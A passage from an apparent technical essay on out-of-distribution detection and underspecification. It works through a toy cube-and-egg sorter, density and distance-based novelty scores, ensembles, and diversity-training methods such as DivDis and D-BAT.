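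Their follow-up, *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), describes how real networks get close to it. Preserving a feature that never varies in training does not help the network fit the training data, so the usual pressure towards small weights shrinks that feature. With $C$ classes, the learned features tend to vary along only the $C-1$ directions that separate the classes.

The sorter has two classes, so the features keep only a single direction, from "rube" to "blegg", and lose size. Colour and shape are each enough to predict the label, which makes the concept ambiguous and also lets the network discard one of them. If it keeps only colour, the red egg lands among the red cubes, and a novelty score computed from these features will be low because they no longer show that the egg combines a familiar colour with the wrong shape.

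Networks pretrained on a broad range of images keep much more information. Unlike the classifier's own features, theirs work well for detecting images from other domains but poorly for detecting unfamiliar classes within the right domain. When Yang and colleagues set thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, pretrained features led to accepting, on average, only 0.9% of images from other domains but 79.7% of images from unfamiliar classes in the right domain. Training such a network further on the narrow task makes its features collapse again. Yang and colleagues instead use pretrained features to check that an image is from the right domain, then use the classifier's own features to look for unfamiliar classes within it.

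Even two sets of features may not cover every kind of novelty. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) picked the learned features that best exposed one set of unfamiliar images and found that those features did worse on other sets. The best features depend on the kind of novelty, which an engineer usually doesn't know when choosing them.

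### Why counting every combination fails

Joint frequencies catch the red egg, but counting complete combinations of every available feature leaves most combinations empty when there are many features. With $k$ yes-or-no features, there are $2^k$ combinations. Ten features give 1,024, and 20 give over a million, of which 1,000 training objects can fill fewer than 0.1%.

Suppose the features are independent and each is present half the time. With 10 features, about 38% of new objects show a combination that never occurred in training. With 20 features, 99.9% do, so a detector that flags every unseen combination would flag almost everything and be useless. Real features are usually correlated, so real data contain fewer distinct combinations and the percentages are lower, but they still rise with each added feature.

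Finer measurement causes the same problem. Most new cubes match an old one if the sorter rounds sizes to the nearest centimetre, but hardly any do if it rounds to the nearest thousandth of a millimetre. Le Lan and Dinh note that changing coordinates can change a density but not the probability of a whole cell, though somebody still has to choose the cell boundaries.

A workable compromise is to count how often each pair of feature values occurs. Twenty yes-or-no features form 190 pairs with 760 cells in all. Under the same assumptions, each cell would hold about 250 of the 1,000 objects, so an empty cell would suggest that the combination is novel. This count would detect the red egg, but not an object whose only oddity is a combination of three features.

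### Unseen combinations that a model can handle

Large training sets also lack many combinations of concepts. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tabulated nouns against adjectives in LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images from the web, and found that most pairs never occurred. "Melted apple" is one of their examples of a rare or missing pair. A model that failed on every unseen pair would be nearly useless, so an unseen combination is not automatically a reason to distrust a prediction.

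Researchers study this ability as *compositional* or *combinatorial generalisation*. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) notes that combinatorial generalisation has no agreed definition, and identifies one kind in which only the combination of features is new. The standard example of this kind is to train on blue circles and red squares and test on blue squares, which is the same as the red egg example but with different shapes.

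Uselis and colleagues trained networks to name two attributes of an image, such as the colour and identity of a digit. Each attribute had $n$ possible values, and each value appeared in training with only $k$ values of the other attribute. With $n=3$ and $k=2$, the networks were almost perfect on combinations they had seen. On unseen combinations, accuracy fell by about 78% for recognising digits but only 3% for recognising the orientation of a shape.

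They also tried $n=3$ with $k=1$ and gave the networks four times as many images of the same combinations, but accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60–80% lower. As on the conveyor belt, each colour occurs with exactly one shape, so the labels for colour and shape are interchangeable, and no number of further examples of these combinations could separate them. Adding new combinations did help, and once training covered more than about three quarters of the grid, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% on most of the datasets.

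The networks that succeeded had learned features that were close to *linearly factored*, meaning that the features of a red egg are a vector for "red" plus a vector for "egg". Uselis and colleagues prove that if the factoring is exact and the vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to get all the others right. For ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 of the 100 combinations. The sorter has only two colours and two shapes, so two combinations per value already include all four, leaving no others to predict.

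*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) finds part of this structure in CLIP and SigLIP, two families of large networks pretrained on images with captions, and reports that it goes together with higher accuracy on unseen combinations. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero and Barbiero (2025) trained more than 5,000 vision models and improved accuracy by 23% over their baselines with a network designed for compositional generalization. Relations between objects seem to be harder than attributes. Every model tested in *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025) struggled to combine relations reliably.

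Every unseen combination in these experiments has a right answer, because the labels give each attribute separately. The sorter's labels don't, so a network with perfectly factored features would recognise the red egg as both red and an egg but still have no basis for choosing a bin.

### A procedure for choosing and recording the representation

Somebody has to make these choices, and a later reader of the scores needs to know what they were.

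1. List the changes that should raise an alarm and the changes that should not. For the sorter, unseen pairings of colour and shape belong on the first list, along with sizes far from 10 cm. Which way up an object lies belongs on the second. When in doubt, keep the feature. A missing feature can never trigger an alarm, and its absence can make a change in the inputs look like a change in the labelling rule.
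2. Choose features that preserve everything on the first list, and check that they do. Take pairs of inputs that differ in one listed respect, such as a red cube and a red egg, and confirm that the representation separates them. If the features come from the classifier itself, repeat the check whenever the classifier is retrained.
3. Decide which features to score jointly. Group the ones whose combination might affect the label, keep the groups small enough that the training data can fill most of their plausible cells, and score the rest separately.
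4. Fix the units, the transformations and whatever the density is measured against. Then rescore a few objects under an equally sensible alternative, such as weight in place of edge length. If an object crosses the alarm threshold, the verdict depends on the coordinates, and the record should give the reason for preferring one set.
5. Store all of this with the scores, including the features left out, the width of any bins, the comparison distribution if there is one, and the versions of the training data and of any network that computes features.

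For the sorter, the record might read: "Colour and shape, with two values each, are counted jointly. Edge length in centimetres is scored separately, as density per centimetre. Orientation and surface texture are ignored. The reference set is the original 1,000 objects." The 10 cm red egg then has an unseen combination of colour and shape but an ordinary size, while the 20 cm red cube has a common combination but an extreme size. Keeping the two scores separate shows whether the combination or the size caused an alarm, which a single combined score would hide.

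## Computing a novelty score

The sorter's record determines which features to compare. To turn those features into a novelty score, most procedures fit a model to the training inputs and measure how poorly a new input matches it. They then set the threshold for raising an alarm using familiar inputs held out from the fitting.

### A score for size

The score for edge length uses only two fitted numbers, the mean of 10 cm and the standard deviation of 1 cm. A new object of size $x$ gets the *standardised distance* $|x-10|/1$. The 20 cm red cube and the 20 cm red egg both score 10, and the 10 cm objects score 0.

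To set the threshold, an engineer measures another 1,000 objects from the original belt and finds the score that only 5% of them exceed. If the sizes follow a bell curve, this score is about 1.96, so the alarm sounds below 8.04 cm and above 11.96 cm. A belt carrying 10,000 familiar objects a day would then produce about 500 false alarms a day. A threshold of 4 would cut them to fewer than one a day and still catch the 20 cm cube. But 1,000 objects are far too few to measure such a low rate, so the engineer would have to rely on the assumption that the sizes follow a bell curve.

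Held-out objects show how often the detector flags familiar inputs, but not how many unfamiliar ones it misses. To estimate that, researchers usually train on one dataset, treat another as unfamiliar, and report the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of familiar inputs that the detector accepts against the share of unfamiliar ones it accepts, as the threshold moves from strict to lax. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the area as a ranking probability. For a novelty score $s$, it is

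$$\text{AUROC}=P\big(s(X_{\text{out}})>s(X_{\text{in}})\big)+\tfrac12 P\big(s(X_{\text{out}})=s(X_{\text{in}})\big),$$

where $X_{\text{in}}$ is a random familiar input and $X_{\text{out}}$ a random unfamiliar one. A perfect score gets 1, random guessing gets 0.5, and a score below 0.5 ranks more pairs backwards than forwards. If another factory's cubes average 12 cm, also with a standard deviation of 1 cm, standardised distance from 10 cm has an AUROC of about 0.86.

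The usefulness of an alarm depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are, which the AUROC doesn't reflect. If one object in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the detector catches all such objects at a 5% false alarm rate, only about 2% of its alarms are real.

### Likelihood and the house numbers

For images, a *generative model* can replace the bell curve. This neural network learns a probability density over whole images, and training adjusts it to give the training images as high a density as possible. The novelty score of a new image $x$ is $-\log p(x)$, and the threshold is again the value that 5% of held-out images exceed. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to Christopher Bishop, who in 1994 fitted a model to inputs with only 16 features from four classes and used it to detect a fifth class.

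The method failed badly on larger inputs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a generative model, on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Their results are in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the log-likelihood of the unfamiliar images was higher by about 3,300 bits on average. Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

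Zhang and Wischik argue that this result is not a paradox. House-number images have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less, so they sit near the middle of the training distribution. Similarly, if a supplier sent the sorter only cubes very close to 10 cm, each would have a higher probability density than the average training cube. The gap in average log density can't exceed one half with one feature, but it could reach 1,536 with 3,072 independent features. They conclude that density is a reasonable test for outliers but not for whether an input came from another distribution. Novelty in the sense of low input density concerns outliers, whereas most benchmarks test which distribution an input came from.

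### Typical values, not just high ones

An unusually high density can also indicate novelty. A bell curve in $d$ dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, is densest at its mean, but nearly all its samples lie about $\sqrt d$ away because there is far more volume at that distance. With 3,072 dimensions, the distance is about 55, and fewer than one sample in a trillion comes within 50 of the mean. An input at the mean would therefore have the highest possible density but be unlike anything in the training set.

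Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turn this into a test:

1. Fit a generative model and average $-\log p(x)$ over the training inputs.
2. Compute the same average for a batch of new inputs. The score is the absolute difference between the two averages.
3. Draw many batches of the same size, with replacement, from held-out familiar inputs. Score each one and set the threshold at, say, the 99th percentile.

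A batch can contain a single input, but Morningstar and colleagues point out that the test gets noticeably weaker as batches shrink. Li and colleagues object that what counts as typical depends on the statistic. For example, the point at the centre of the bell curve is extremely unusual in its distance from the mean, but ordinary in the average of its coordinates, which is close to zero for nearly every sample.

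Morningstar and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using several statistics at once. For Glow, they use the log density and the two terms that add up to it, one for the image's internal code and one for how much the network stretches the space around the image. They compute all three for every training image and fit a one-dimensional density to each statistic. A new image's score is the sum of the logs of these three densities, and the engineer sets the threshold by deciding how many held-out images to reject. The method, called *density of states* after a term from physics, helps when the log density looks ordinary but its two terms don't. With a model trained on celebrity faces and tested on CIFAR-10, the typicality test had an AUROC of 0.634, and density of states had 0.861.

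### Dividing out the background

Another repair compares two generative models. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) tried to detect DNA from unknown bacteria. They found that a sequence's likelihood depended heavily on its proportion of the letters G and C, which varies between bacteria but is not the best feature for identifying them. Likelihood alone detected the unknown bacteria with an AUROC of 0.626.

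To remove such background effects, they train a model $p$ on the original inputs and a model $p_0$ on copies with about 10–20% of the letters or pixels randomly replaced. The replacements destroy distinctive patterns but leave the overall composition roughly intact. A new input's score is $\log p(x)-\log p_0(x)$, and a low value suggests novelty. The threshold can come from held-out familiar inputs as before, but choosing the replacement rate requires some unfamiliar examples, real or simulated. With pictures of clothing as familiar inputs and handwritten digits as unfamiliar ones, the ratio raised the AUROC from about 0.09 to more than 0.99.

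That success doesn't carry over to every model. Morningstar and colleagues compared the methods on Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, with these AUROCs:

| Score | Celebrity faces | House numbers | CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 other classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.914 | 0.064 | 0.520 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.914 | 0.064 | 0.520 |
| Typicality, one image at a time | 0.848 | 0.870 | 0.548 |
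| Density of states | 0.976 | 0.973 | 0.569 |

Likelihood ranked house numbers as the more familiar images about 94% of the time. Reversing the score would fix the results for house numbers but ruin those for faces. The ratio made no difference here. *Resultant* (2024) shows why the ratio can fail. Subtracting $\log p_0$ widens the average gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs only if the background model gives the unfamiliar ones a higher average log density. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, points out that an engineer also has to work out what the background is before modelling it. No method in the table does much better than guessing on CIFAR-100, whose images look like CIFAR-10's but show different things.

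### Distances in a network's features

A classifier's own features offer a cheaper description of an image than a generative model does. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the *Mahalanobis distance*, which extends standardised distance to several correlated features. They run the training images through the network, record the feature vector $f(x)$ for each, and compute the mean $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for the spread within classes. A new input's squared distance to the nearest class is

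$$D^2(x)=\min_c\,\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

With size as the only feature, both classes have a mean of 10 and a variance of 1, so the 20 cm cube has $D^2=100$ and $D=10$, as before. The covariance matters when there is more than one feature. Suppose the sorter records height and width, each with a mean of 10 cm and a standard deviation of 1 cm, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. An object 12 cm high and 12 cm wide has $D\approx2.1$. One that is 12 cm high and 8 cm wide has $D\approx8.9$, although neither measurement is unusual by itself.

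Colour and shape don't vary within a class, so their variance is zero and $\Sigma$ has no inverse. This is a good reason to count combinations of colour and shape separately.

Lee and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.939 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and images of house numbers as the unfamiliar data. They raised it to 0.991 by nudging each input slightly towards its nearest class before scoring it, and by combining distances from several layers of the network, with weights learned from validation examples.

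The Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that real features fail a statistical test of this assumption, and they dropped it. Their method stores every training image's feature vector, scaled to length 1. It scales a new input's vector the same way, measures its straight-line distance to every stored vector, and uses the $k$th smallest distance as the score. They used $k=50$ for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) applies this method. To set the threshold, it sorts the scores of $n$ reference inputs and takes the one at position $n(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen false alarm rate.

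On the belt, with $k=50$, a 10 cm cube would score about 0.06 cm and the 20 cm cube about 8.4 cm. This works only without the scaling step, because dividing a single positive number by its own length always gives 1, which would make every object identical. For image networks, however, Sun and colleagues found scaling essential.

On one CIFAR-10 network and five unfamiliar datasets, nearest-neighbour distance had an average AUROC of 0.946, against 0.865 for Mahalanobis distance. However, Mahalanobis distance did better on house numbers (0.978 against 0.955), though much worse on photographs of scenes (0.696 against 0.899).

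### What Li and colleagues found

A distance computed from a network's features can't detect a difference that those features don't capture. To find out how often this happens, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each of several unfamiliar datasets, they trained an *oracle*, a linear classifier, on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, then tested it on new images of both kinds. A real detector has no unfamiliar examples to learn from, so the oracle estimates the best that any score based on those features could do. On the harder datasets, even the oracle could not separate the two sets cleanly. Li and colleagues call its remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a linear classifier can miss differences that a curved boundary would find. However, a detector without the oracle's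 examples is unlikely to find those differences either.

Even when some features distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images, the others may obscure the difference. Li and colleagues ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, on familiar and unfamiliar features together. They then kept the number of leading directions, from 32 to 256, that gave the Mahalanobis distance its best AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and, for the two transformer networks, closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. An engineer can't get this gain in practice, because the best directions depend on which unfamiliar images will arrive.

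A small experiment shows the problem. A network trained to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy was then shown dogs. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats', presumably because whatever distinguishes a cat from a truck also fits a dog.

Another popular score uses the classifier's highest label probability instead of distances, and flags an input as novel when that probability is low. Li and colleagues argue that this confuses two kinds of uncertainty, because a classifier can be unsure how to label a familiar input and confident about an unfamiliar one. ImageNet photographs that contain several objects are familiar but get uncertain labels, and uncertainty scores separated them from unfamiliar classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures are unfamiliar,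 but a network labelled them as confidently as ordinary photographs. Across 14 networks and three unfamiliar datasets, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones. The sorter can make both mistakes. A grey sphere that the trainers label by tossing a coin is common but gets an uncertain label, while the 20 cm red cube is unfamiliar but gets a confident label under both the colour rule and the shape rule.

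The same criticism applies to generative models. For the factory whose cubes average 12 cm, a bell curve correctly centred on 10 cm gives an AUROC of 0.86, but one centred far below 10 cm gives 0.92, because it ranks cubes as more novel the larger they are. Li and colleagues use an equivalent example to show that a worse model of the training data can be a better detector. They found the same with ImageNet features, where detection improved steadily as they replaced the fitted covariance with one that ignored the data.

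This is hard to reconcile with *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, which describes density estimation as the best possible method in theory. That is true only if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the chosen coordinates, by the likelihood-ratio argument in the previous section.

### Where the scores still work

Feature distances work well when unfamiliar inputs look very different from the training data, and better training helps. Sun and colleagues used *contrastive* training, which pulls the features of images with the same label together and pushes those of other images away. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, this reduced the average share of unfamiliar images accepted from 29% to 11%. The share was still 39% for CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10.

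Larger networks trained on more varied data also detect novelty better. In Li and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar ImageNet classes, the highest-probability score failed to flag 77% of images with a standard network and 56% with a very large one pretrained on images from the internet. Some of the gains from pretraining are overstated, because some networks had already been trained on the supposedly unfamiliar classes. Even with the largest network, the oracle's error stayed above 5%.

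Showing the classifier some unfamiliar examples during training is less dependable. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as an "anything else" class. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice. They separately trained a classifier to be uncertain on a broad set of outside images. It got better at detecting most unfamiliar classes, but its accuracy on altered images of familiar classes fell by more than 10%.

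Their criticism applies most strongly to using one score to detect every input from outside the training distribution. An engineer who has listed the changes that matter has an easier task, because a test set can include them. The sorter's two fitted numbers are enough to detect unusual sizes.

### What theory can guarantee

Fang and colleagues asked when a detector trained only on familiar inputs is guaranteed to approach the best achievable performance as its training set grows. No algorithm has this guarantee if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap without restriction, and ruling out overlap isn't enough in general to provide it. They concluded that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

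*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens the result for inputs that don't overlap. Suppose every unfamiliar object has exactly the same size, one that the original factory never produces. A detector can't learn that size from any finite set of training sizes. It has to accept sizes between the ones it trained on to avoid rejecting most familiar objects, but it may then accept every unfamiliar object too.

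This changes when there is a known gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose familiar sizes always fall between 7 and 13 cm, and unfamiliar ones are always more than 1 cm outside that range. The sorter can then accept anything within 1 cm of a training object. This is the nearest-neighbour method with $k=1$ and a threshold of 1 cm. It never accepts an unfamiliar object, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as training data accumulate. Because the familiar range has a known maximum width, Garov and Chaudhuri can also bound in advance how many training objects are needed. Without a known maximum width, the detector still succeeds eventually, but no single number of training objects is enough for every case. They prove similar results when the two kinds of input don't overlap and one of the densities changes smoothly at a known maximum rate.

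They suggest that detectors may do better in practice than the impossibility results imply because real data and benchmarks often have helpful properties of this kind. The original belt doesn't meet the gap condition because its support has no edge. An engineer who wants the guarantee has to decide where familiar sizes end and how far away unfamiliar ones will be, and can't confirm that distance from the training data.

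## Finding rival hypotheses and measuring their disagreement

An engineer can compute a novelty score from the training inputs alone. To measure hypothesis disagreement, the engineer has to find several hypotheses that fit the labelled data, then score how far their predictions differ on a new input. Finding the hypotheses is the harder step, because ordinary training produces one and does not identify the others that would have fitted just as well.

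### All the rules that fit

The *version space* is the set of all hypotheses consistent with the training data. For the sorter, we can write it out in full if colour and shape are the only features. There are four kinds of object and so 16 ways to label them. The training data settle two of the four labels, because red cubes are rubes and blue eggs are bleggs. Four hypotheses remain:

| Hypothesis | Red egg | Blue cube |
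|---|---|---|
| Colour rule | rube | blegg |
| Shape rule | blegg | rube |
| "Both" rule: a rube must be red and a cube | blegg | blegg |
| "Either" rule: a rube need only be red or a cube | rube | rube |

*When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) writes $\mathrm{DIS}(\mathcal{H})$ for the inputs on which at least two hypotheses in a set $\mathcal{H}$ disagree. Here, those inputs are the red eggs and the blue cubes.

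One labelling mistake can empty the version space. If a trainer calls a single red cube a blegg, none of the 16 hypotheses fits all the data. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, therefore use a looser set, which they call $\varepsilon$-optimal:

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon}=\{f\in\mathcal{F}\;:\;\mathcal{L}_p(f)\le\varepsilon\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ contains all the hypotheses under consideration, and $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ is the average loss of $f$ on the training distribution $p$. Statisticians call a closely related set, the models almost as accurate as the best one, a *Rashomon set*.

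For a neural network, even the looser set is far too large to search. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that a sufficiently flexible network can fit the training data and still label the new inputs in any way. With 100 new inputs and two labels, there are about $10^{30}$ possible labelings.

Lee and colleagues reduce the problem by comparing hypotheses only on a batch of unlabelled inputs from deployment, treating two hypotheses as the same if they label the whole batch identically. If the batch contains red eggs but no blue cubes, the sorter's four rules count as two. If it contains neither, they count as one, and an engineer cannot detect the ambiguity from the batch. Even with this reduction, the engineer has to work with a small sample of hypotheses, and how they draw it determines whether the red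 egg looks ambiguous.

### Different seeds, same rule

The usual way to sample rival hypotheses is to train a *deep ensemble*, a set of networks with the same design and training data but different random seeds. The seed sets each network's initial weights and the order in which it sees the training examples.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, ran an experiment much like the cube-and-egg one. In their training images of simple drawn shapes, colour, shape, scale and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on images that broke these links. All three kinds of network classified by colour almost 100% of the time, and ten runs with different initial weights gave much the same result. With colour left out, the networks classified by scale. The researchers attribute the preference for colour to its being simpler to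 describe than shape, so that far more settings of the weights produce a colour rule than a shape rule. On photographs of faces, no single feature dominated to that degree.

Ten networks trained on the sorter's 1,000 objects could easily all learn colour. If each gives the 10 cm red egg a 90% chance of being a rube, they don't disagree, so the egg gets the same score as an ordinary red cube.

Independently trained models can also agree because they all combine the predictive features in a similar way. In a small test with three equally predictive features, Lee and colleagues found that such models all relied on the three roughly equally. If every network in the sorter's ensemble weighted colour and shape equally, each would give the red egg about a 50% chance of being a rube. The prediction would look uncertain even though the networks agreed.

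Ensembles sometimes collapse onto one rule and sometimes don't, so an engineer can't assume either outcome. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) reports that when colour perfectly predicted the label in training, ensembles of three became fully confident and disagreed on virtually all test images. With a different shortcut, the members agreed more as training went on.

Jain and Bates (2025) defend seed ensembles in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*. They split an estimate of epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty about a label that comes from not knowing which hypothesis is correct) into a part due to random seeds and a part due to which examples were in the training set. To measure the second part, they gave the training examples random weights and retrained. This part was on average about 11% as large as the first for CIFAR-10, and 66% as large for a set of 900 skin lesion images. They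 conclude that deep ensembles capture most of the uncertainty.

That conclusion doesn't apply to the red egg. The theory behind the estimate assumes that enough data would identify the correct parameters, which Jain and Bates concede is doubtful for neural networks. The assumption is false on the belt, and reweighting the examples doesn't help, because every reweighted training set still contains only red cubes and blue eggs.

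### Approximate posteriors

A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior*, a probability for each hypothesis, and updates it on the data to get a *posterior*. The colour rule and the shape rule give every training label the same probability, so the data never change the ratio of the two rules' probabilities. If the colour rule was 99 times as probable as the shape rule at the start, it is still 99 times as probable after 1,000 objects. An exact posterior therefore keeps every rival, but in proportions that come entirely from the prior. A neural network's prior is usually a distribution over its weights. If most well-fitting weights produce a colour rule, as Scimeca and colleagues found, most of the posterior will probably be on colour rules too.

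Exact posteriors are impractical to compute for large networks, and approximations that need less compute tend to explore even fewer hypotheses. The *Laplace approximation* places a bell curve around one trained network's weights. *Dropout* switches off random units, so repeated passes of the same input give different predictions. *DADAgger* (2023) uses dropout because training an ensemble takes too much compute. Both methods produce variations on a single network, and if that network sorts by colour, its variations probably will too. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) describes how, once a model has learned a spurious feature, its uncertainty estimates also follow that feature, and it can be highly confident where it is wrong.

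### DivDis: training the hypotheses to differ

The remaining approach is to reward hypotheses for differing, as Lee and colleagues do in DivDis ("Diversify and Disambiguate"). They introduce the method with pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, which a classifier could sort by animal or by background.

DivDis uses one network with several *heads*. The heads share all the layers that compute features, and each adds its own final layer, so each head is a separate hypothesis. Training repeats these steps:

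1. Run a batch of labelled training examples through the network and penalise each head for its errors with the usual cross-entropy loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}}$.
2. Run a batch of unlabelled deployment inputs through it. For each pair of heads, estimate how often each combination of predicted labels occurs, and penalise the pair if one head's predictions carry information about the other's.
3. Penalise any head whose overall proportions of labels on the unlabelled batch stray from a chosen distribution $p(y)$, such as the proportions in training.
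4. Adjust the weights to reduce the total.

The penalty in step 2 is the mutual information between the two heads' predictions $\hat y_i$ and $\hat y_j$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}(f_i,f_j)=D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. In the pairwise penalty, it gives the mutual information between two heads' predictions, which is zero exactly when the predictions are statistically independent. (This differs from the mutual information between an input's label and the correct hypothesis.) The regulariser in step 3 is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(f_i)=D_{\text{KL}}(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y))$. The total loss is the sum of the cross-entropy losses of all the heads, $\lambda_1$ times the mutual-information penalties of all the pairs, and $\lambda_2$ times the regularisers.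 The engineer chooses the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$.

Suppose the sorter has two heads and an unlabelled batch with equal numbers of red cubes, blue eggs, red eggs and blue cubes. All four rules in the version space have zero training error, so only the extra penalties separate them:

| Rules learned by the two heads | Share each labels "rube" | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and colour | 50%, 50% | 1 bit |
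| Colour and "both" | 50%, 25% | 0.31 bits |
| "Both" and "either" | 25%, 75% | 0.12 bits |
| Colour and shape | 50%, 50% | 0 bits |

Two heads that both learn colour get the largest penalty. If one head learns colour and the other learns shape, they get no penalty, and the regulariser doesn't penalise them either if $p(y)$ is half rubes and half bleggs.

Lee and colleagues avoid rewarding the heads for opposite answers because a head could copy another's predictions and flip them on the unlabelled batch. It would then disagree completely with the other head without using any new feature.

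DivDis ranks the unlabelled inputs by the total distance between the trained heads' predictions. A person labels the few inputs at the top, and DivDis keeps the head that predicts the most of these labels correctly. One labelled red egg would be enough for the sorter to choose between colour and shape. A person can also compare the heads without new labels by looking at which part of a training image each one responds to.

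### What DivDis achieved

Lee and colleagues' main test used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds. They removed the exceptions from the training set, so that every waterbird was over water and every landbird over land. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. An ordinary network scored 7.0%, and a two-member seed ensemble scored 34.8%. Using extra labels to choose the ensemble's better member raised its score only to 36.0%, presumably because neither member had learned to recognise birds reliably. DivDis with two heads scored 82.4%.

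The gain was much smaller on the chest X-rays in which drains indicate a collapsed lung. The AUROC for patients without a drain rose from 0.717 to 0.737.

The number of heads also matters. In another test, each image was a collage of four pictures, and any one of them was enough to predict the label. The best accuracy on house numbers rose from 66.5% with two heads to 75.1% with four. On the hardest picture, a photograph of an object, four heads reached only 53.4%. Guessing would give 50%, and a network trained directly on that picture reached 68.7%.

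### The wrong mix of unlabelled inputs

DivDis works best when the rival rules are independent on the unlabelled batch. If only 10% of the batch is red eggs and blue cubes, in equal numbers, then colour and shape agree on the other 90%, and their mutual information is 0.53 bits. They are still the best pair of the four rules, but the heads can reduce the penalty further by disagreeing about ordinary red cubes and blue eggs.

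D-BAT, a method from the same year that appears in *Agree to Disagree* (2022), needs an even more unusual batch. It trains networks one after another and penalises each pair on every unlabelled input by

$$-\log\big(P_1(0)P_2(1)+P_1(1)P_2(0)\big),$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the two networks' probabilities for labels 0 and 1. The bracket is the probability that they disagree if each draws a label at random. Two networks that both give an ordinary red cube a 99% chance of being a rube incur a penalty of 3.9, although both are right. If they are 99% confident of opposite labels for a red egg, the penalty is only 0.02.

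Benoit and colleagues tested D-BAT and DivDis on images that paired a handwritten digit with a car or truck, and varied how often the two cues conflicted in the unlabelled data. D-BAT did best when the cues always conflicted, and DivDis did best when they conflicted half the time. At other conflict rates, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. In separate tests on more realistic images, switching from the best network design or pretraining method to the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points.

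Adding hypotheses didn't fix this. On Waterbirds, with the second-best network, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 57.1% with both two and five hypotheses. There is also a theoretical reason to expect little from adding hypotheses alone. Benoit and colleagues prove that, for $n$ unlabelled inputs, there can be $2n-1$ hypotheses that all fit the training data, agree pairwise on at most half the inputs and are all no better than guessing. Diversity training therefore still relies on the network's inductive biases to find rules that a person might have intended.

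Other losses encourage disagreement less strongly. Ginsberg and colleagues train a classifier to avoid a given label on possibly shifted inputs, but to spread its probability evenly over the other labels instead of committing to one.

### Aligned AI's tank detector and ACE

The company Aligned AI recreated the tank fable with real pictures. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman trained an image classifier on tanks in bright weather and empty forests in dull weather. As in the story, it separated the training pictures perfectly but failed on new ones in which brightness and tanks were less closely linked. Their algorithm then used the new, unlabelled pictures to produce a second classifier and find the images on which the two disagreed most. Those images made it obvious which classifier had learned to recognise tanks, and the second one sorted the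 new pictures correctly.

The post shows sample images but gives no loss function, training procedure or accuracy figures. A reader asked for technical details and was told they would be in a forthcoming paper. Without these details, nobody could reproduce the result or compare it with DivDis.

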